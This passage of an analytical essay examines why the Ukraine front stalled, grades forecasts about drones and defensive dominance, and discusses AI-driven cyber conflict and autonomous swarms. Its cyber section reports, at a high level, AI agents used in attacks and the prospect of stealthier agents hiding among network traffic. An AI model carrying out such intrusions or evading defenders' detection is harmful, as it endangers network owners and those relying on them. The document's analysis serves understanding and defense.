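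Davis also allows that commanders can still achieve surprise by deceiving or destroying enemy sensors. Some attackers now organize their units to do this. Nastenko and Kofman (2026), in *Drone Assault and the Future of Maneuver in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, discuss a Ukrainian assault regiment that pairs a small infantry force with a large drone component. If such units became common, drones might also reduce the losses involved in attacking.

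### Testing the causes

If one cause alone explains the stalemate, it should be present where the front froze and absent where attackers broke through. The table checks the record for this pattern.

| Possible cause | Present in the 2023 stall? | Present in 2024–2026? | Absent at Kharkiv (2022) and Kursk (2024)? | Slowed both armies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance from the air | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
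| Strike drones in large numbers | No | Yes | Yes at Kharkiv, mostly at Kursk | Yes |
| Mines and prepared positions | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Too few infantry | Partly | Yes | No, the defenders were short of troops | Yes |
| Poor training and coordination | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Weak air power | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limits on Western aid | Yes | Yes | No | No, only Ukraine |

Mines and prepared positions best explain the stalemate, which is close to what Biddle argues. CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine* also attributes Ukraine's slow progress in 2023 to Russia's fortifications. At the offensive's peak, Ukraine advanced about 90 meters a day on the southern front. Strike drones fail only in the first column, but that failure is important because Ukraine did not use more than 200,000 drones a month until 2025, well after the front had stopped.

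Limits on Western aid can explain why Ukraine attacked badly or ran short of shells, but not why Russia, which received none, also failed to break through. Their effect on Ukraine is also disputed. National Review's *The Myth That Ukraine Was Slow-Rolled By Biden* cites Biddle's account of the 2023 offensive as evidence that late deliveries did not decide it, since the United States went to great lengths to get equipment there in time. But Watling and colleagues stressed that much of the equipment arrived late and that the new brigades had little time to train.

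Air power was weak throughout the war, including at Kharkiv and Kursk, so its weakness can't explain why some attacks worked. The stalemate may still have depended on it. In the webinar, Biddle said that suppressing air defenses takes long, expensive practice, which the Russian air force never had. An air force that could suppress them might hit drone crews and artillery far behind the line, but no one in this war has been able to try.

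Training and coordination matter. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to better use of drones, but much more to combining them properly with infantry and artillery. Yet these improvements have not restored the pace of Ukraine's 2022 advances. After months of preparation, Operation Vivaldi advanced at most a quarter as far as the Kharkiv offensive had in five days.

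The best evidence that drones caused the stalemate comes from Ukraine's shortage of infantry. A thin line should be easy to break, as the Russian line at Kharkiv was in 2022. In 2025 Russian soldiers slipped through thinly held Ukrainian sectors, but the line did not collapse. The obvious explanation is that drone crews several kilometers back were doing the work that infantry and reserves used to do.

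Biddle's theory can accommodate this if those crews count as the depth of the defense, but then drones supply that depth. Another explanation consistent with the theory is that the attackers lacked reserves. In Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*, the analyst Michael Kofman says that Russia's losses in 2025 kept it from building substantial reserves, so it had few troops to send through a gap. Both explanations are probably partly right. The first seems stronger, because any reserves would still have had to cross the kill zone.

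Mines, trenches and artillery were enough to freeze the front in 2023, and drones probably kept it frozen after Ukraine ran short of shells and soldiers. The test in the table works poorly here because it is designed to find a single cause. When either of two causes could stop an army on its own, removing one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary.

### What one war cannot separate

Bad weather comes closest to an experiment on the effect of drones. Fog grounds many drones for a day or two, while the mines, trenches and soldiers' training stay the same. One Ukrainian officer estimated that at least three times as many Russians could slip into Pokrovsk in rain or fog as on a clear day. Taken at face value, this means that on clear days drones were stopping about two thirds or more of the Russians who could otherwise have got in. But fog also hides soldiers from machine gunners and artillery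 observers, and this is one officer's estimate for one city.

The Starlink cutoff of February 2026 suddenly weakened Russia's drones but not Ukraine's. One analyst told the Kyiv Independent that it was a game changer. Together with better Ukrainian tactics and Russian mistakes, it tilted the drone balance toward Ukraine. Over the following months Russia's gains shrank to almost nothing, while Ukraine gained about as much territory as it lost. This suggests that a drone advantage helps an army stop an enemy's advance more than it helps the army advance. But Ukraine had attacked before the cutoff, and Russia was running short of soldiers at the same time, so drones don't explain the whole change.

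Most of the causes also reinforce one another. Drones force infantry to spread out, thin lines are easier to infiltrate, and drones are the best weapon against soldiers infiltrating in ones and twos. An army short of soldiers buys more drones, which kill enemy soldiers and worsen the other side's shortage. Mines stop vehicles, which drones then destroy. Even with perfect data, there would be no clear way to divide the stalemate among these causes by percentage.

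Better data could still narrow the question. Both armies know how many drones, shells, mines and soldiers they had in each sector and how far each attack got, but neither publishes these records. Comparing hundreds of sectors month by month would show whether the front moved faster where drones were scarce and other conditions were similar. The records couldn't settle the effect of air power, because no sector had an attacker who controlled the sky. Salinas and LeVay point to another missing case, a battle in which two large armies with plenty of drones meet on the move, before either has dug in.

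## How the forecasts fared and what they teach about AI-driven competition

Almost five years of war have tested many of the older forecasts, at least in part. The table scores Hammes's eleven claims by number, then the main rival forecasts, against evidence from Ukraine up to early December 2026.

| Forecast | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Units that move near the front become visible and open to attack | Right | True since 2024, though columns still drove 60 km at Kharkiv in 2022 |
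| 2. Defenders launch hundreds or thousands of loitering munitions at each brigade-size attack | Partly right | Drones came in huge numbers, but few attacks were that large |
| 3. Commanders concentrate fire instead of troops | Right | Both armies attack in small groups and send many drones to one place |
| 4. Taking ground costs much more than holding it | Partly right | True of prepared positions, but thin lines broke at Kharkiv and Kursk |
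| 5. Modern attackers can still beat outdated defenders | Untested | The defenders who collapsed were too few, not outdated |
| 6. Land-based weapons dominate coastal waters, less so farther out | Partly right | Russia's fleet left Ukraine's coast, but Ukraine also hit ships in a distant port |
| 7. Drones threaten air bases, then lasers and microwaves strengthen the defense | Partly right | Drones destroyed bombers on the ground, but lasers and microwaves played no significant part |
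| 8. Networks of small satellites survive attack | Untested | There is no public record of an attack on satellites in orbit |
| 9. Hacking gives attackers no reliable battlefield advantage | Right | Hacking played a limited part in the fighting |
| 10. Defenders cope better with electronic warfare | Partly right | Cables and generators helped, but attackers found the jammers and used cable too |
| 11. Wars of conquest become less likely | Untested | One war can't show how often wars happen |
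| Scharre: cheap drones in large numbers get past defenses | Partly right | Ukraine stopped over 90 percent, but the rest did growing damage |
| Scharre: swarms of cooperating robots change warfare | Untested | Ukraine has run only small trials, usually with three drones |
| Scharre: robots lead an advance in place of soldiers | Untested | Only a few small attacks have used robots this way |
| 2020 writers: autonomous drones launched from trucks overrun a front | Untested | Most drones still need a pilot |
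| 2020 writers: a 20-year lead in weapons lets a small force win | Untested | Both armies acquired drones at about the same pace |
| O'Hanlon: computers and robotics change fastest, most sensors and vehicles slowly | Right | So far, but the forecast runs to 2040 |
| Biddle: how armies fight matters more than their weapons | Partly right | Explains 2022 and 2023 well, but drones later held very thin lines |
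| Garfinkel and Dafoe: growing numbers help attackers, then defenders | Untested | The number and the kind of weapons changed together |

None of the 19 forecasts is plainly wrong, which is suspicious because, as Garfinkel and Dafoe point out, attempts to forecast shifts in the offense-defense balance have often failed. Before the First World War, most analysts missed a shift that machine guns and barbed wire had already caused. These forecasters may have been unusually good, but more likely their wording was too loose for events to contradict.

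### Problems with the scores

Hammes gave no dates, so how accurate his forecasts look depends on when someone checks them. In the war's first weeks, *Russia learns the perils of aggression in an age of defensive dominance* called the title of Hammes's article prescient. Six months later, after Ukraine's advance at Kharkiv, claim 4 would have looked wrong, but by the end of 2023 it looked right again.

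Claim 4 also has no threshold, because Hammes did not say how much more an attacker must spend. By CSIS's estimates, the exchange ratio was two or three to one in Ukraine's favor for most of the war and nearly eight to one in the first half of 2026. The claim held for most of the war if "much more" means three to two, but only in 2026 if it means five to one.

The word "dominant" adds to the problem. Hammes distinguishes offense dominance from the temporary advantage an attacker gets by choosing the time and place. The distinction is sensible, but it makes successful attacks easy to explain away. A supporter of the forecast can call Ukraine's advance into Kursk a temporary advantage and attribute any lasting success to an outdated defender.

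The word "revolution" is just as vague. According to Laird's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (2026), O'Hanlon thinks the war has "revolutionized the close fight." The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* calls the change evolutionary. The two may agree entirely about what drones do. O'Hanlon's 2018 forecast was clearer because it defined its grades of progress. Moderate progress meant an improvement of a few percent to a couple of tens of percent, high progress meant 50 to 100 percent, and revolutionary progress meant that weapons could do important tasks they could not attempt before.

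The verdicts also depend on wording, because turning Hammes's essay into eleven testable claims after the event meant choosing how to phrase them. Claim 2 is close to untested if read literally, since armies made few brigade-size attacks once drones were plentiful, but it is right as a forecast about the volume of drones. "Partly right" is a compromise between the two readings.

### What separated hits from misses

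The forecasts that described a mechanism fared best. Claims 1 and 3, about what happens to units that move and how commanders respond, both held up. Claim 4, about who wins, needs qualifications. But a forecast can also describe a mechanism too specifically. Hammes expected lasers and microwaves to do a job that interceptor drones now do.

Forecasts about individual fights were more accurate than forecasts about whole wars. Hammes argued that the defense would dominate tactically and inferred that aggression would become less likely, but that inference depends on what leaders believe. According to War on the Rocks, Russia invaded even though American intelligence knew beforehand that it would attack and had an accurate picture of its plan.

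Forecasters correctly predicted the number of machines but mostly overestimated their autonomy. Hammes expected "swarms of autonomous hunters," but in October 2025 Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the drones in Ukraine were mostly remote-controlled and "not really working cooperatively in any way."

The war only partly contradicts the idea that the balance between attack and defense settles for decades. Particular advantages shifted quickly, as when Russia's method of cutting supply roads worked in 2025 and Ukraine's version worked better in 2026. The difficulty of taking ground from a prepared enemy changed much less. Forecasters should therefore say whether they are predicting one army's lead over another or the general difficulty of attacking, because evidence about one can easily mislead about the other.

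### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 military technology forecasts from the 1990s, nearly all for the year 2020. The forecasts came from a group of army officers, a think tank, a news magazine, O'Hanlon's 2000 book and an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

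The average was 0.76. Forecasts about information, which covered sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87. Those about physical things such as weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65.

These scores are high, but they measure whether a technology existed. A forecast scored 1, the maximum, if any advanced country had a system that was tested, on sale or in experimental use. One of the 81 forecasts was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. Such a forecast can score 1 regardless of whether the swarms help the attacker or the defender.

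Kott and Perconti excluded forecasts about how armies would fight, although they found many of them exceptionally prescient. For example, they left out a 1998 article by Biddle on theories of future warfare because it made few specific technology predictions. Most forecasts about drones and defense are also about how armies would fight, so 0.76 is probably too generous a starting estimate for claims like those of Hammes.

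They also did not count technologies that appeared but that no one had forecast, which they consider a much deeper limitation than the difficulty of grading. Both worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, which benefits if long-range forecasts look like a good guide to research spending.

Forecasts do much worse when they must also get the date right. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year. The margin was 30 percent of the forecast's length, or six years either way for a 20-year forecast. Only 14 percent of forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with about 38 percent of shorter ones. The two studies looked at different forecasts, but the stricter test probably explains much of the gap between that 14 percent and Kott and Perconti's 76 percent.

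O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, regraded the 29 technologies from his 2000 book and kept 19 of the original grades, mostly where he had expected little change. He had forecast "high" progress in eight areas and changed all eight grades. Seven had made only moderate progress, while progress in robotics had been revolutionary.

A forecaster who had written "moderate" beside all 29 would have matched 24 of the revised grades, five more than O'Hanlon did, but would have missed computers and robots, the changes that mattered most. Hit rates favor cautious forecasts, so they are a poor way to judge forecasts meant to warn of rare, large changes.

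Official visions of future war may do worse than either study suggests. The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020* looked back at the American military's blueprint from 2000 and called it naive and shortsighted. This is one magazine's opinion, not a measurement, but it concerns whether officers understood the wars ahead of them, which neither study assessed.

### How to write a better forecast

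A forecast about the balance between attack and defense can fail only if it has a domain, a measure, a threshold, a date and a probability. Here is one way to turn "drones make defense dominant" into such a forecast:

*During 2027, neither army will advance 30 kilometers or more within ten days on the front in Ukraine. Probability: 90 percent.*

The test applies to the land front in Ukraine. It measures advances by the straight-line depth of ground that the Institute for the Study of War maps as held, excluding areas with only infiltrators. No offensive of 2026 was deep and fast enough to show that maneuver had been restored.

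Three rules cover ambiguous cases. The sector must have been part of the front for at least 60 days, which excludes a surprise attack across a quiet border like the one into Kursk. A planned withdrawal, like Russia's from Kherson, does not count as an enemy advance. If a ceasefire stops the fighting, the forecast is still judged on what happened during the year.

The last advance that would have counted as a breakthrough was at Kharkiv in September 2022, so four full years have passed without one. A common rule for rare events adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a starting estimate of (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 17 percent, for a breakthrough in the next year.

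The chance should be lower than this figure because the kill zone is far deeper than it was in 2023 and a ceasefire would prevent any advance. Russia's trouble replacing its losses is a reason to raise it, since a line that is running out of infantry can fail suddenly. A 10 percent chance of a breakthrough seems reasonable, though 5 or 20 percent would also be defensible.

Anyone can then score the forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a breakthrough and 0 for none. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. The 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 without a breakthrough and 0.81 with one. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

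One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen. Thirty such forecasts, for different years, wars and types of combat, would start to show who understands the balance between offense and defense. Some should also predict casualties, such as Russian casualties per square kilometer taken, because an army can gain ground with few casualties without ever breaking through.

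### Robot armies

Most of the forecasts that remain untested involve machines that work without pilots. In *Drone Wars Endgame*, a February 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, RussellThor tried to work out what drone warfare would look like near its physical limits. RussellThor expected drones to fight autonomously and communicate by laser if necessary, which would defeat jamming. RussellThor also expected soldiers with rifles to become obsolete on the front line soon, followed by soldiers in vehicles.

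Fiber-optic cable and onboard guidance, rather than the lasers RussellThor had in mind, have since made jamming less effective. There are far fewer riflemen, but they still hold the positions. One commenter on the post objected that both air forces in Ukraine are weak. Another thought that aircraft at 40,000 feet would destroy the larger supply drones and let the small ones run out of power.

Autonomy would remove the need for thousands of trained pilots and clear radio channels. Production would then limit an army far more than people do, which changes how much protection a defensive advantage gives. Suppose an attacker must spend 3 dollars for every dollar the defender spends. Two countries with equal output are then fairly safe from each other. But if one doubles its output of robots every six months and the other every twelve, the first produces twice as much as the second after a year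 and passes the 3-to-1 ratio it needs to attack after about 19 months. After two years, it produces four times as much.

From then on the faster-growing side has enough forces to attack successfully, even though defense is as dominant as before. In this example the defensive advantage delays a successful attack by only about a year and a half. Russia and Ukraine have not been able to outgrow each other like this, partly because neither can double its infantry every six months.

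Whether cooperating swarms would favor attackers or defenders is less clear. Scharre told Rodriguez that 10,000 drones working together are very different from 10,000 drones that each look for their own target. A swarm could help an attacker by striking from several directions at once. Scharre also mentioned minefields that repair themselves, which would help a defender because clearing a lane through one would achieve little. In October 2025, Scharre expected the change to take several decades. Guidance software for single drones has improved quickly since then, but cooperation between drones is a separate problem.

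Scharre also suggested that swarms could weaken deterrence, because governments can count an enemy's tanks but cannot easily tell whose swarm software is better without fighting. If both sides believe they would win, war becomes more likely, even if defense really is dominant. But Scharre thought AI might help countries detect an attack coming, which would make surprise harder.

Another concern is that swarms on both sides could react to each other faster than people can follow, and escalate a clash before anyone decides to. Stock exchanges can halt trading when automated systems push prices too far, but two armies have no similar mechanism. The war in Ukraine has given little evidence about this danger because human pilots have set the pace of drone combat.

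### Does a technical lead decide a war?

The leads in Ukraine lasted from a few weeks to about a year, far less than the 20 years that some writers on advanced AI had imagined before the war. These leads helped armies take or hold ground, but none decided the war.

The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts and how quickly an army can use it. At the pace of Russia's advance at Huliaipole, about 300 meters a day, an army would gain roughly 12 kilometers during a six-week lead. At the pace of Ukraine's advance at Kharkiv, about 15 kilometers a day, it would gain more than 600. A short lead could therefore decide a war if it restored fast movement, while a much longer one might not if the attacker still had to cross a kill zone on foot.

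Scharre told Rodriguez that in most tactical revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first or having the best version. A Ukrainian firm built a fiber-optic drone early, for example, but Russia was the first to use such drones in large numbers.

Leads stayed short partly because Russia and Ukraine bought many of the same Chinese parts and could examine each other's wreckage. An AI system that runs in a distant data center leaves no wreckage to copy. If AI also does much of the work of designing its successors, the leader could pull further ahead while the other side catches up with an older version. Neither side's lead in Ukraine grew this way, so the short leads there are weak evidence against a decisive lead in AI.

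Nuclear weapons put a separate limit on what a lead can achieve. According to Laird, O'Hanlon argues that China's decision about Taiwan will not depend on how many Patriot interceptors the United States has left, because the stakes of a war between nuclear powers are so much larger. The same reasoning applies to better drones. A country whose army could cross any front in a week would still have to consider what a nuclear-armed enemy might do if its own army collapsed.

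### Cyber conflict

AI agents already carry out attacks largely on their own in cyber conflict, but not yet in robot warfare. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers. Some are nearly opposites. For example, attackers have to get through every layer of defense, but they need to succeed only once. Defenders design and monitor their own networks, but attackers choose whom to strike and when.

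Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense in cyber conflict, partly because people use "balance" to mean different things, including money spent, damage done, the power to threaten, and the daily inconvenience of security. Published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation alone differ by a factor of a million. Defining the balance is therefore at least as hard in cyber conflict as it is on land.

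Garfinkel and Dafoe made a forecast that events can test. They expected automated searches for software flaws to help attackers at first, and defenders once the searches could find nearly every flaw. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has not fixed.

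| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if a fifth of fixes never reach users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

Better searching eventually leaves the attacker with nothing, but only if every fix reaches users. If a fifth of the fixes never arrive, even a perfect search leaves 20 of every 100 flaws open to attack. Expecting some fixes not to arrive is more realistic. "We all have systems we can't patch," said Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

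By the autumn of 2026, the search for software flaws had sped up greatly. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in early November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

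On November 24 the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using AI agents with software that security professionals had built to test defenses. According to the agency, as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agents work faster than human attackers who lack these tools, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run in large numbers.

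But the agency found that none of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits the right-hand column of the table, where the advantage comes from unfixed flaws. It doesn't show that AI has made well-maintained systems easier to break into.

The statement also echoes Hammes's argument about movement. Agents that try everything make a lot of noise on a network, so defenders can easily detect them, much as attackers reveal their position by crossing open ground. The agency warned that this may change if developers prioritize stealth in future tools. Unlike a soldier crossing a field, who must be physically present in it, a program may be able to hide its activity among normal traffic.

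The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders can use AI too, but not in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, one of the November statement's three authors, has said that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defense is not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can let an agent fail a thousand times, but if a defender's agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's network, it causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

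Whether the attackers' advantage lasts depends on how quickly defenders adapt. According to a 2026 RUSI commentary, there were similar fears in the 2000s about easy hacking tools such as Metasploit, which became standard equipment for both sides, and the greatest danger lies in the transition. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with the NCSC, describes how defenders could keep an advantage by using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate attacks, and automate part of the response.

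AI is advancing fast enough that such judgments can become outdated within days. On December 1, a week after its statement about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Models that can find their own way into a network may not need the neglected weaknesses that attackers relied on in the autumn.

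The agency has also made a forecast that comes close to having all five parts. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This gives a domain and a date, but the probability is less clear. Martin quotes the agency as saying "highly likely," while the headline of Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) has only "likely." British government analysts use "highly likely" for about 80 to 90 percent and "likely" for about 55 to 75 percent. The forecast also needs a measure and a threshold, such as an attack with steps chosen by AI that cuts off power or water to at least 10,000 homes for a day.

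None of this changes the score for claim 9. O'Hanlon warned a month before the invasion that the United States and its allies were vulnerable to paralyzing cyberattacks from Russia or China. Hacking then played a fairly limited part in the invasion, and Lohn thinks this gives some support to those who doubt hacking's value to attackers. But that evidence comes from before AI agents became common, and the attacks the NCSC describes hit organizations, not armies in battle. The claim could still fail in a later war.

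### Limits of the comparison

The two armies in Ukraine have been close enough in technology that neither could exploit a new weapon for long before the other responded. A war between unequal sides could go very differently, as Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020 suggests. The static front is therefore better evidence about war between rivals who keep pace with each other than about war between a leading AI power and a country far behind it.

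The war also has a long, mostly fixed land front. According to Laird, O'Hanlon thinks this is why drones changed the close fight so much. A defender can fill a fixed front with drones, but cannot place tens of thousands of them along every route an attacker might take. O'Hanlon thinks Korea would be the most similar case, because both sides have fortified a predictable line for decades. A war in the Baltic states would involve more movement. Around Taiwan, defenders could try to jam Chinese satellites, use decoys, and rely on submarines, which are still hard to detect.

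Cyber conflict has no front. Depth, distance and the time it takes to bring up reserves help a defender on land, but none of them has a close equivalent on a network. Fixes and attack tools can also be copied with almost no effort. Once someone writes a fix, millions of computers can install it the same day, whereas a net over a road protects only that road.

The hardest limitation to account for is that almost everything known about drone warfare involves human pilots. Autonomous drones would have no crews nearby to kill, but they would have a new weakness. If a whole fleet runs the same software, an enemy who finds one flaw in it could disable every drone at once, much as SpaceX cut off Russian units along the entire front in February 2026.
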